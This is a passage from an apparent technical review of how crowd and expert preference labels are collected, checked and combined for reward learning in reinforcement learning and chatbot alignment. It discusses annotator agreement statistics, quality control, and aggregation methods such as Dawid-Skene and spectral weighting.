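Yuan and colleagues did not compare their results with those from a constant reward. On six of their nine hopping, walking and running datasets, AWR lost 12% or less without the true reward. IQL trains its policy by similar weighted copying, so a constant reward would probably do well there too. The close match between crowd and scripted labels on these tasks could mean that both sets of labels were good, or that the labels had little effect on performance.

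A reward learned from labels can still hurt performance on a task where a constant reward is enough. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, IQL scored 87.1 with the reward the simple network learned from the crowd's labels, but only 22.7 with the one the transformer learned from the same labels. A good score on such a task at least shows that the learned reward didn't harm the policy.

The driving results raise a similar problem, because the trained policies may have done little more than reproduce the recordings. For each scenario, Yuan and colleagues recorded 800 trips by a medium-level driver, which succeeded 40% to 80% of the time, and 200 by an expert, which succeeded at least 95% of the time. Between 51% and 84% of the recorded trips should therefore have been successful, and the trained policies succeeded 52% to 85% of the time. But the reward did make a difference in the left-turn scenario,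 where policies succeeded 70% of the time with crowd labels and just over 50% with either scripted labels or the hand-designed reward. However, the crowd's first rule was that a car which finishes is better, which is close to the measure of success.

HalfCheetah's medium-replay dataset provides better evidence, because Shin and colleagues found that CQL learned very little from a constant reward on it. Yuan and colleagues trained CQL with the crowd's labels and reached 41.9, against 45.0 with the true reward and 42.8 with scripted labels. The two teams used different implementations, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap Shin and colleagues found is so large that the labels very likely mattered.

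Yuan and colleagues report that crowd labels consistently beat scripted ones across five Atari games, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the differences were well within the variation between runs. The advantage was clearest in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The policy scored 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted ones, compared with 79.9 with the true reward. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that a simple reward misses. The clips lasted only two seconds, so many probably ended before the score changed. A script that adds up points would rate all such clips the same, but a person can see whether the paddle is about to meet the ball.

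The task with 4,000 pairs gives stronger evidence that the agent learned from the labels. Workers compared clips of a simulated walker on five attributes, including its speed, the height of its torso and how human it looked. Yuan and colleagues trained a single policy that took a target for each attribute as an input. When they changed the targets every 200 steps, the walker's speed and height changed accordingly, which a constant reward couldn't have produced. They also showed five people three clips, with the target for human likeness set low, medium and high. All five picked the high-target clip as the most human-like, and four picked the low-target clip as the least. The test was tiny, but no one had written a reward for human likeness.

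### Small sets of expert labels

Many offline methods have relied on much smaller sets of human labels, which Kim and colleagues released in 2023 with a reward model called Preference Transformer. Yuan and colleagues describe these sets as small batches of expert feedback. For Hopper and the two-legged Walker2D, the sets contain 500 pairs from each medium-replay dataset and 100 from each "medium-expert" dataset, which mixes medium and expert behaviour. Gao and colleagues explain that the annotators watched 3-second clips and followed criteria much like those the crowd later received. For instance, an unstable landing counted against Hopper even if it had travelled further.

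Gao and colleagues trained IQL on these labels with a standard reward model, and Yuan and colleagues did much the same with their crowd's labels.

| Dataset | True reward | Expert labels | 2,000 crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 97.4 | 64.3 (500 labels) | 87.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 107.4 | 86.3 (100 labels) | 94.3 |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 82.2 | 69.5 (500 labels) | 67.3 |
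| Walker2D, medium-expert | 111.7 | 90.8 (100 labels) | 109.4 |

The crowd's labels gave better results on three of the four datasets, but there were 4 to 20 times as many of them, and the two teams used different software. The comparison therefore doesn't show which set is better per label. A fair test would have both groups label the same pairs.

The software alone can make a large difference. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, Kim and colleagues scored 11.6 with a standard reward model, while Gao and colleagues scored 64.3 with the same type of model and the same 500 labels. Gao and colleagues kept the reward for Hopper and Walker2D from falling below zero, because performance on some of these tasks collapsed without that limit. They suspect that negative rewards encourage the robot to fall, since falling ends the episode and stops the penalties. The limit favours staying upright whatever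 the annotators said, and they acknowledge that it builds in an assumption that may not match the true reward.

Reusing these stored labels spares annotators further work. Gao and colleagues could test a new method on human preferences for hopping, walking and manipulating objects without asking anyone to label another pair. Yuan and colleagues released their collection partly so that other researchers could do the same. Labels given during training are less convenient to reuse with other recordings because they describe the behaviour of one policy.

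### Waiting for the next question

The method of Shin and colleagues uses each answer to choose the next question, so annotators may have to wait between questions even though the recordings already exist. It trains several reward models, usually seven, and picks the pair of segments on which their predictions disagree most. If a fraction $p$ of the models prefers the first segment, the disagreement is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the models are evenly split. The search can stop at any time and return the best pair found so far, but the method must first retrain the models on the latest answer, which takes time.

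Updating the models between questions took too long with real people, so the six participants in Shin and colleagues' maze study each answered 100 random questions. The algorithm then chose its 15 labels from the questions they had already answered. This removed the wait but didn't save the participants any work. They gave 600 answers in total, and each policy learned from 15 of them.

Yuan and colleagues tried a compromise in a small experiment with 100 newly collected crowd labels. They gathered 20 labels on random pairs, fitted the reward models, and then selected two further sets of 40 pairs, refitting the models between the two. Workers could label each set without interruption, but collection had to pause for computation before the second and third sets.

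## How reliable are crowd labels?

The crowd labels that Yuan and colleagues collected trained many agents about as well as error-free labels did. However, an agent's performance doesn't always reflect the quality of its labels, so researchers also measure the labels directly. If the task has a known reward, such as a game's score, they can calculate accuracy, the share of answers that match it. Most language tasks have no such reward, so researchers measure how often annotators agree with one another or with the people who set the task.

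These measures can give very different impressions of the same labels. If two annotators each pick the better behaviour with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that they agree is

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

If two annotators are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, they will agree on only about 68% of pairs. Shared mistakes raise agreement. If all annotators pick the longer response, they will agree perfectly, even if the longer response is often worse.

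Some agreement is also due to luck. Two people answering at random will agree on half of all two-way choices and a quarter of four-way ones. Many papers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. When annotators choose between two options and pick each half the time, 68% agreement gives a kappa of 0.36. When they answer on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

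### An error rate of 12% to 37%?

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) simulated crowds of annotators for robot tasks. They gave most of the simulated annotators error rates between 15% and 40%, because Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) had reported human error rates of 12% to 37% in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Those earlier figures don't describe individual people.

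For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues made 12 recordings of an agent at different stages of training. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched two recordings side by side and picked the better performance or answered "Not Sure". Brown and colleagues collected six labels for each pair and kept the most common answer. They dropped a pair if the vote was tied or "Not Sure" won, which left 54 to 59 pairs per game. They then compared the remaining answers with the game's score.

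The error rates therefore measure majority votes among six workers, and the individual workers were probably less accurate. If six people were each right 60% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 75% of the time, excluding ties, and the real votes were right 76% of the time on average across the eight games. So the simulated individuals in *Crowd-PrefRL* are about as accurate as real groups of six.

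The accuracy range of 63% to 88% that Brown and colleagues give in their main text is too narrow, because their appendix lists 58.6% for the racing game Enduro. That is 34 correct answers out of 58, an error rate of 41%, and random guessing could easily produce the same result.

The accuracy of the crowd's votes was a poor guide to how well the agent learned. On Beam Rider, the votes were only 63% accurate, but the policy scored 3,457, compared with 3,336 when the researchers used the true ranking. On Pong, the votes were 80% accurate, but the policy did worse than the best recording. An overall error rate doesn't show which pairs people got wrong, and confusing two nearly equal performances does less harm than preferring the worst to the best.

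Brown and colleagues expected these labels to be a worst case because some workers might click at random. The workers had only a brief description of each game's goal, so a crowd given detailed rules and examples might well do better.

### Mistakes, close calls and different aims

A label that disagrees with a game's score isn't necessarily a mistake. Ibarz and colleagues compared human labels with error-free ones on nine Atari games and found that the human labels were clearly worse in three. One was Montezuma's Revenge, where people marked down clips in which the character died, although dying doesn't lower the score. They were judging the agent by a different goal. Mislabelling probably also contributed to the worse result, because this game is very sensitive to it.

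Low accuracy in comparing clips that are nearly equally good can be harmless. In Q*bert, where the player changes the colour of tiles by hopping on them, the reward model trained on human labels didn't distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a short clip. This mattered little, because its reward matched the score well over longer stretches of play.

Annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, though they were told to judge only the visible outcome. They may have meant to encourage the agent, but the resulting reward left it stuck repeating behaviour that achieved nothing.

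Language tasks leave even more room for real differences of opinion. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, such as inattention or confusion over unclear guidelines, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience. Researchers can reduce the noise by improving the task, but they should record and study the disagreement. The causes can also interact. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that people from different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

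In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the most common causes of disagreement between annotators. They found that annotators preferred different responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, two datasets of chatbot responses, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. They then read samples of these disagreements and listed possible reasons for each. The most common was response length, which they named in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Another was an ambiguous prompt, in about a fifth of each sample. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error.

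The study's method can't fully support that conclusion, because the researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement from the texts without asking the annotators. Their list of reasons includes mistakes in the responses but not carelessness by annotators. If a bored worker clicked at random on a pair with one long and one short response, the disagreement would look like a difference of taste about length. The study shows that taste could explain most disagreements, but it doesn't establish how many were caused by taste.

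### How much do annotators agree?

Published agreement figures for preference data vary widely, partly because some researchers count every answer and others discard the outliers first.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. With every answer counted, any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was higher for law (0.50) than for the arts (0.35), as one would expect if taste plays a part.

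Agreement between annotators sets an upper limit on a model's performance only under extra assumptions about why they disagree. The paper treats the experts' 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper limit for a model trained on these labels. But if each expert were right 83% of the time and mistakes were independent, the experts would also agree on about 71% of pairs, and a perfect model would match 83% of individual answers and 92% of majority votes.

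*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot responses, far above the figures Zhang and colleagues calculated from unfiltered answers.

| Preference data | Answers per pair | Kappa | Answers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 3 experts | 0.43 | All |
| MultiPref | 2 crowd workers and 2 experts | 0.27 (weighted) | All |
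| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 annotators | 0.39 (weighted) | All |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3 to 5 annotators | 0.89 (weighted) | The three closest, without heavily disputed pairs |

Suppose five people compare two responses on the HelpSteer3 scale, from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and answer 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3. The filter keeps 2, 2 and 1, which nearly agree, and the final label marks the second response as better. Neither the label nor the agreement figure includes the ratings of the two people who preferred the first response.

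Wang and colleagues attribute their high kappa to strict recruitment and quality control as well as to this filter, but the figure doesn't separate their effects. In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), weighted kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after human reviews and the same kind of filtering.

Better instructions can raise agreement without hiding anyone's view. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), three experts judged each pair of responses from models that handle both images and text. After the researchers improved the instructions, the rate at which the experts' judgments did not conflict rose from 63% to 75%, so at least some of the earlier disagreement came from the original instructions.

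### Agreement with the people who set the task

High agreement among annotators is of limited use if they all understand the task differently from the people who set it. Ziegler and colleagues tested for this on two tasks, continuing a story in a positive tone and summarising Reddit posts. Two of the researchers answered the same 100 questions per task as the freelancers, picking the best of four texts each time.

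| Who is compared | Positive tone | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 25% | 25% |
| Two freelancers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| A researcher and a freelancer | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

These figures come from the appendix to Ziegler and colleagues' paper, which gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between pairs of freelancers. The main text gives the same numbers for agreement between freelancers and researchers. The two versions can't both be right, but in either case the freelancers agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other. Even the researchers, who had designed the task, chose different texts about 40% of the time.

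If the appendix is right, the freelancers agreed with one another on summaries more often than with the researchers. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it could also come from a habit that the freelancers shared and the researchers didn't. Their preference for copied sentences, which Ziegler and colleagues suspect was partly a way to work quickly, may have been such a habit.

Freelancers had instructions to reject summaries containing information that wasn't in the original, but none to reject copying. Copied sentences are usually accurate, so rewarding copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries from the copying models accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from models trained on human-written summaries.

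Annotators also preferred copied text to summaries written by people, but accuracy doesn't explain this preference. They chose the first three sentences of the original over the human summary for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that the annotators were judging a different kind of quality from the one the researchers intended.

More labels wouldn't have solved this problem, because random mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, but a shortcut shared by annotators keeps biasing the reward model in the same direction. The evaluations already used the majority vote of three annotators, who came from the same workforce that labeled the training data, so a policy that had learned the shortcut scored well. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe a problem in a summary or propose a correction. Two annotators might disagree about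 which problem is worst but still agree that both are real.

### Are experts better?

Expertise seems to help most when judging requires special training. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares crowd and expert ratings of empathy in written support. The median weighted kappa between the two groups was only 0.33, and the crowd gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 measures. However, these were ratings of single conversations, and if a worker overrates everything by the same amount, the error cancels out when that worker compares two responses.

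A crowd's majority label came much closer to an expert's on a simpler task, labelling hate speech on TikTok. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert labelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them. Agreement rose to 96.3% on items where the crowd was unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with one another (kappa of 0.65 against 0.47). These results support using the majority vote, but they come from a single expert and from category labels rather than comparisons.

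*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares preference labels from experts and crowd workers. In the MultiPref dataset, two experts and two crowd workers labeled each pair of responses. On 2,885 of the 10,461 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, but the groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of those 2,885. On another dataset, the researchers who built the benchmark and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners on 8.5% of comparable items, so hiring experts doesn't guarantee agreement with the people who set the task.

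However, these reversals don't prove that the groups have different standards. Suppose all four annotators came from one group, each had an independent 80% chance of choosing the response that most people prefer, and we split them into two teams of two. Among response pairs where the members of each team agreed with each other, the teams would still pick opposite winners 11% of the time. Researchers would also need to compare two sets of annotators from the same group to separate a real difference between experts and crowd workers from ordinary variation. Variation within a group is large, since the two experts in MultiPref gave different answers on 50.1% of all response pairs.

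Companies can select annotators who share their judgement. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), OpenAI used four criteria to choose labellers, one of which was agreement with its researchers. This should improve agreement with the people who set the task, but it screens out competent workers who hold different views.

### Workers who ask a chatbot

A worker paid to compare two long responses can paste both into a chatbot and submit its choice. Wang and colleagues prohibited this for HelpSteer3-Preference, though they encouraged annotators to check facts with an internet search. They also required annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. Reviewers can check these justifications, but workers can generate them with a chatbot too, and the ban alone doesn't show how many workers complied.

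Undetected AI help could make labels look more reliable than they are. If several workers consult the same chatbot, they will agree more often, but their answers will no longer be independent and will share its biases. Jha tested three AI models as judges and found that they reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs when the two responses swapped places. Wang and colleagues warn that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses.

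All three of Jha's AI judges agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Chatbot use among the crowd workers could explain this. Jha suggests another possible explanation, that developers train such models mostly on preferences from paid crowds, but could not test it without information about the models' training data.

### Catching bad labels before they are used

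Gold questions are test questions with known answers, like those Scale used to screen freelancers. Suppose workers must get at least eight out of ten gold questions right, with two choices each. Someone clicking at random would pass about 5% of the time, and someone who answers 90% of questions correctly would pass 93% of the time. If each worker gives only 50 useful labels, these ten questions add a fifth to the work.

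Gold questions work best when the answer is obvious, but such questions mainly catch carelessness and show little about how a worker judges close pairs. Gold questions can even reward a shortcut if the people who supplied the answers also use it. To catch workers who favor copied summaries, a project would need gold questions in which a copied summary is clearly worse than a paraphrase.

Repeated items test a worker's consistency without requiring a known answer. The project shows the worker the same pair again later, preferably with the two responses swapped, and checks whether the choice is the same. Someone clicking at random will contradict themselves half the time. A worker with unusual but stable tastes will be consistent, so this check helps separate carelessness from a real difference of opinion. It can't detect a shortcut such as always picking the longer response, which also produces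 consistent choices.

A qualifying test before the job starts doesn't delay training once labeling begins, but most other checks do. A worker's first answers can't be used until that worker has answered enough gold questions, and a repeated item is useful only after the worker has answered it twice. The HelpSteer filter requires answers from at least three people for each pair. For *HelpSteer2*, the vendor also had at least two people review every annotation.

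*Cheems* (2025), a project that built reward models for Chinese, used an even slower process. Two professional annotators worked independently and had to reach 90% agreement. They discussed any differences and resolved them using the written guidelines, not personal judgement. Serious disputes went to other teams and finally to the algorithm's developers. Each annotator completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, before any further review.

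## How can many unreliable labels be combined?

Screening removes the worst workers, but the rest still make mistakes. The simplest remedy is to ask several people about the same pair and take the majority answer. If three workers each have a 75% chance of picking the better clip, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

$$0.75^3 + 3 \times 0.75^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.84$$

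Five such workers reach 90% and seven reach 93%, so each additional pair helps less than the last, but the labelling work grows in proportion to the number of workers.

A majority vote also gives every worker the same say. Suppose one worker is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. The majority is right if the best worker is right and at least one of the others agrees, or if the best worker is wrong and both of the others are right:

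$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.4^2) + 0.1 \times 0.6^2 \approx 0.79$$

The project would have got better labels from the best worker alone, for a third of the work.

### Weighting the votes

A better rule gives each vote a weight that depends on the worker's accuracy. Suppose both clips are equally likely to be better before anyone answers. A worker with accuracy $p$ picks clip A with probability $p$ if A is better and $1-p$ if B is better, so a vote for A multiplies the odds in A's favour by $p/(1-p)$. If the workers make their mistakes independently, these factors multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each worker's vote has the weight

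$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The clip with the larger total weight is the more probable winner.

| Worker's accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 30% | −0.85 |

In the example, the two weaker workers have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can't overrule the best worker, and the labels are 90% accurate again. Six workers who are each 60% accurate would all have to agree to outweigh one who is 90% accurate. Someone who clicks at random gets a weight of zero. A worker who is right only 30% of the time gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

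### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The weights are useful only if someone knows how accurate each worker is. Gold questions can provide an estimate, but Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 that the workers' own answers can be enough to estimate accuracy. Their procedure starts with the majority answers as a provisional answer key and scores each worker against it. It then turns the scores into weights, uses them to work out a new key, and repeats the scoring and weighting until the results stop changing.

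The provisional key overstates the accuracy of weak workers, because their own votes helped to make it. In the example, the best worker agrees with the majority on 82% of pairs and the other two on 76% each. If the procedure recorded only the winner of each weighted vote, these estimates would not change, since the two weaker workers would still outvote the best one whenever they both disagreed with that worker. Dawid and Skene's method instead keeps a probability for each answer. When the two weaker workers disagree with the best one, the first set of weights gives them only a 69% probability of being right, so the next scoring credits each of them with 0.69 of a correct answer and the best worker with 0.31. With enough pairs, the estimates gradually approach 90%, 60% and 60%.

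This works because accurate workers agree with others more often. The best worker agrees with each of the others on 58% of pairs, while they agree with each other on only 52%. If $s = 2p - 1$ measures how far a worker is above chance, then for any two workers who err independently,

$$\text{share of agreements} - \text{share of disagreements} = s_i s_j$$

The three differences are 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so the best worker's $s$ is either $\sqrt{0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04} = 0.8$ or −0.8. The first value means 90% accuracy, while the second would mean that this worker is right 10% of the time and the others 40%. Ruling out the second requires assuming that workers are mostly better than chance.

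The estimates also require many shared answers. On 100 pairs, random variation in an agreement rate is about 5 percentage points, too much to distinguish 52% from 50%. In a large crowd where each person labels only 50 pairs, the estimate for each person will be rough.

Dawid and Skene's full model gives each worker a separate error rate for each correct answer, so it can allow for someone who tends to pick the left-hand clip. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) compares it with other methods on three datasets that Mechanical Turk workers labelled. The table gives the percentage of labels that were wrong after combining the workers' answers.

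| Method | TREC | Bluebird | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34.9 | 21.3 | 10.3 |
| Dawid–Skene | 30.0 | 12.0 | 7.3 |
| A simple spectral method | 43.0 | 27.8 | 49.1 |

Dawid–Skene removed between a seventh and nearly half of the majority vote's errors. The simple spectral method, which also infers reliability from patterns of agreement, did worse than majority vote on all three datasets. It requires every worker to label every item and describes each worker with a single accuracy rate, and either restriction could have hurt it. All three datasets contain questions with right answers, so Dawid–Skene's gains may not carry over to preferences.

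### The spectral method in *Crowd-PrefRL*

Chhan and colleagues used a different spectral method, the Spectral Meta-Learner, which Parisi and colleagues published in 2014. It records each answer as +1 or −1 and builds a table of the covariance between each pair of workers' answers. If errors are independent and each clip is equally likely to be the better one, every entry off the diagonal is $s_i s_j$, as above. The table's leading eigenvector then gives each worker a weight roughly proportional to $s$. In the three-worker example, weights exactly proportional to $s$ would be in the ratio 0.8 to 0.2 to 0.2, so the best worker would again outvote the other two. The method needs no tuning and only a few lines of code.

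Chhan and colleagues tested the spectral method by simulating 100 random crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 workers judging clips of a walking robot. The spectral labels were more accurate than majority labels in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points. They were also nearly always more accurate than the best individual worker. Their advantage over majority labels grew as workers varied more in ability, as expected, because counting votes equally does little harm when workers are equally good.

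Chhan and colleagues then trained policies for three simulated robots: a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and a running cheetah. They used only two crowds of 15, chosen for contrast. Spectral labels had been about 4 points more accurate than majority labels for the first crowd and about equally accurate for the second. With the first crowd, policies trained on spectral labels did better than those trained on majority labels on all three tasks, and came close to policies trained on error-free labels on the two walking tasks. With the second, the differences were generally smaller.

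Four points was near the top of the usual range, so the first result reflects a favourable case for the method. Chhan and colleagues ran each method ten times and dropped the two best and two worst runs before averaging. This keeps outliers from skewing the average, but the published error bands cover only the middle six runs and so understate the variation.

The method takes a lot of human work because every worker must label every pair, so a crowd of 15 gives 15 answers for each label the reward model receives. Chhan and colleagues also designed the system for online collection, so if the workers were real people, all 15 would have to be available whenever the policy produced new clips.

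### Judging labels while learning the reward

The methods so far choose one label per pair and then fit the reward model to it. *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2021) combines the two steps. Its model was designed for policies trained on stored recordings, so researchers can collect all the labels before training and use the software to assess the workers after they have left.

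The model builds on Crowd-BT, a method from 2013 that adds a reliability $\alpha$ to the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model predicts that A is better with probability $P_A$, then

$$P(\text{worker picks A}) = \alpha P_A + (1-\alpha)(1-P_A)$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this is the ordinary formula. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the worker's answer has no effect on the reward model. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the predicted probability of any answer can't fall below 30%, so the loss from a single answer is at most about 1.2.

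Crowd-BT gives each worker one fixed reliability. Zhang and Kashima instead estimate a separate reliability for every label, using a small neural network with three inputs: who gave the label, how other workers labelled the same pair, and how much higher the reward model scores one clip than the other. A label from a worker with a poor record can therefore still get a high reliability estimate if good workers gave the same answer. A label that calls two clips equal gets a lower estimate when the reward model scores one of them far higher.

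Training begins by treating almost every label as correct, to get a usable first reward model. It then alternates between updating the reward model with the reliability estimates fixed and updating the reliability estimates with the reward model fixed. Because the reliability estimates depend partly on the reward model, early errors in the model may reduce the weight given to the labels that would correct them.

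Zhang and Kashima tested the model on four Atari games, using a simulated crowd of 2,500 workers whose accuracies varied around an average of 70%. Each worker labelled at most 20 pairs, and each pair received at most ten labels. On Seaquest and Enduro, policies trained with the new model performed better at the end of training than those trained on majority labels. On Breakout and Beam Rider, the two performed similarly by the end, though the policies trained on majority labels took longer to reach that level.

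The extra inputs didn't help consistently. On Breakout, the policy did slightly better when Zhang and Kashima removed two of them and kept only the worker's identity, which makes the model equivalent to Crowd-BT. On Seaquest, taking the reward model's prediction out of the reliability estimate made the results much worse. With three runs per game and no human labels, the study doesn't settle which version a real project should use.

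### Consistently wrong workers

Someone who misreads the instructions and always picks the worse clip is as informative as someone who always picks the better one, provided that the software notices. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each worker a trust value $t$ that multiplies the difference between the two scores:

$$P(\text{worker picks A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t(r_A - r_B)}}$$

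A positive $t$ means the worker tends to agree with the reward model. A worker who answers at random gets a $t$ near zero and has little influence, while a negative $t$ reverses the worker's answers. The software learns the trust values and the reward model together. Unlike the spectral method, it doesn't need several people to label the same pair, because all the workers' answers train the same reward model.

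On Sweep-Into, a simulated robot-arm task, four simulated workers each labelled different pairs, and one of them gave reversed answers. The policy trained with trust values succeeded about 85% of the time. A method that treated all workers alike stayed near zero, and one that filtered out suspicious labels succeeded about half as often as the trust method. On a walking task with five workers, Hosseini and colleagues also tested a version of Dawid–Skene that learned how often each worker was right. It learned more slowly than the trust method and levelled off at a return of about 850, compared with about 950.

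It is impossible to tell from the labels alone which workers are reversed. If every score and every trust value changes sign, the formula predicts the same answers, but a policy trained on those scores learns the opposite behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues start all the scores at zero and all the workers with equal trust, so the majority of workers determines the direction. The method always found the right direction in 200 tests with three reliable workers and one reversed, but never did with one reliable worker and three reversed. Protecting against a majority that has misunderstood the task would require some outside information, such as a few gold questions.

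*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* also allows for misleading workers, though its simulated trainers judged single actions as right or wrong, and the agent also received an ordinary reward. The four trainers had accuracies of 90%, 80%, 60% and 30%. The system estimated each trainer's accuracy during training and weighted their answers accordingly. It chose questions by uncertainty, without considering who would answer. For one virtual adult with diabetes, an agent trained this way kept blood glucose in the target range 88.6% of the time, compared with 80.4% when it asked about random actions.

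Software can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. Hosseini and colleagues describe work by Freedman and colleagues (2026) on inferring the characteristics of different teachers and selecting which to ask. This could avoid wasting questions on unreliable people, but the best workers would have to remain available and answer more often.

### When workers make the same mistakes

All these calculations assume that workers err independently. Suppose that on half the pairs, three workers paste the clips' descriptions into the same chatbot and submit its answer, and on the rest they judge for themselves. If the chatbot and the workers are each right 75% of the time, the majority is right on 80% of pairs instead of 84%. Adding more workers who do the same could not raise that above 87.5%, because on half the pairs they would all submit the same answer.

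Estimating reliability can make this worse. Suppose five people compare chatbot responses. Three always choose the longer response, which is the better one 60% of the time, and the other two read carefully and are right 80% of the time. The first three agree on every pair, so Dawid–Skene would estimate that they are almost always right. The careful readers agree with them on only 56% of pairs, so it would estimate their accuracy at about 56%. The combined labels would be 60% accurate, no better than always choosing the longer response. A project that used each person's true accuracy to weight the votes would get 83%.

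Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods that look for groups of workers whose answers are closely related, combine the answers within each group, and then compare the groups. In a synthetic test, these did better than methods that ignored the groups. In the example, the three shortcut users would count as one worker. But two excellent workers also give nearly identical answers, so the software still has to infer why people agree.

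### What happens to a minority?

The methods also assume that each pair has one right answer, which may not be true of preferences. If 73 people in 100 prefer response A and the other 27 sincerely prefer B, a majority label records only that A won. Dawid–Skene also treats the 27 answers as errors, so people who often side with the minority lose influence over later labels.

Keeping every answer separate preserves more information than taking majority votes. A reward model fitted to all 100 answers puts A about 1 point ahead. Fitted to majority votes of three, it would put A about 1.5 points ahead, because 82% of those votes would favour A, and larger groups would widen the gap further. But even the model fitted to separate answers scores A higher, so a policy trained to maximise that score will still tend to produce A, including for the 27 people who didn't choose it.

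Chhan and colleagues tested whether their spectral weights could reveal such a minority. They simulated 15 workers judging a one-legged robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. After 25,000 training steps, the robot's faster runs tended to have slightly lower jumps, so the two groups often disagreed. The groups' weights separated at about zero, with the minority on the lower side. A negative weight counts a person's vote for one clip towards the other, so the combined label can work against what the minority wants. Hosseini and colleagues' trust values could have the same effect, because the software can't distinguish a person with opposite tastes from one who misread the instructions.

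Chhan and colleagues then simulated 150 workers, 110 in the majority and 40 in the minority, and had software group them by weight. It correctly found two groups. When it combined the answers within each group, about 1% of the minority's labels and none of the majority's were wrong by each group's own standard. A project could use these labels to train a reward model for each group, but Chhan and colleagues didn't do so.

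After 100,000 training steps, the weights no longer separated the groups. The robot's best runs were now both fast and high, so the two groups preferred the same clips even though their aims hadn't changed. Whether a project discovers a minority therefore depends on the behaviour it shows people and on how many people judge the same pairs. In the larger simulation, 150 workers each labelled the same 100 pairs, which would require 15,000 answers in a real project.

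### Three answers on one pair, or one answer on three?

With a fixed number of answers to spend, every repeated label means one new pair fewer. Suppose a project can afford 30,000 answers from workers who are each right 75% of the time and err independently. One way to compare the options is by the information in the final labels. A label that is always right gives one bit of information about which behaviour is better, and a label with accuracy $a$ gives

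$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

| Answers per pair | Pairs labelled | Accuracy of the majority label | Total information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 75% | 5,700 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 84% | 3,700 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 90% | 3,100 |

Labelling each pair only once gives the most information, even though a quarter of the labels are wrong. When several people label the same pair, keeping their individual votes instead of only the majority would recover some of the lost information, but not all of it, because a second label partly repeats the first. New pairs also give the reward model a wider range of behaviour to learn from, which is why, according to Zhang and Kashima, only a few people can label each pair when the budget is limited.

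The calculation assumes that new pairs are plentiful and equally useful, and that the reward model can average out random errors across similar pairs. Hosseini and colleagues' walking experiment gives some support for this. Two reliable workers and three who answered at random all labelled different pairs. Training on 500 to 1,000 of their labels produced poor policies, but training on 3,000 to 5,000 produced good ones because the random answers cancelled out as they accumulated. More labels didn't help in the same way when reversed answers dominated.

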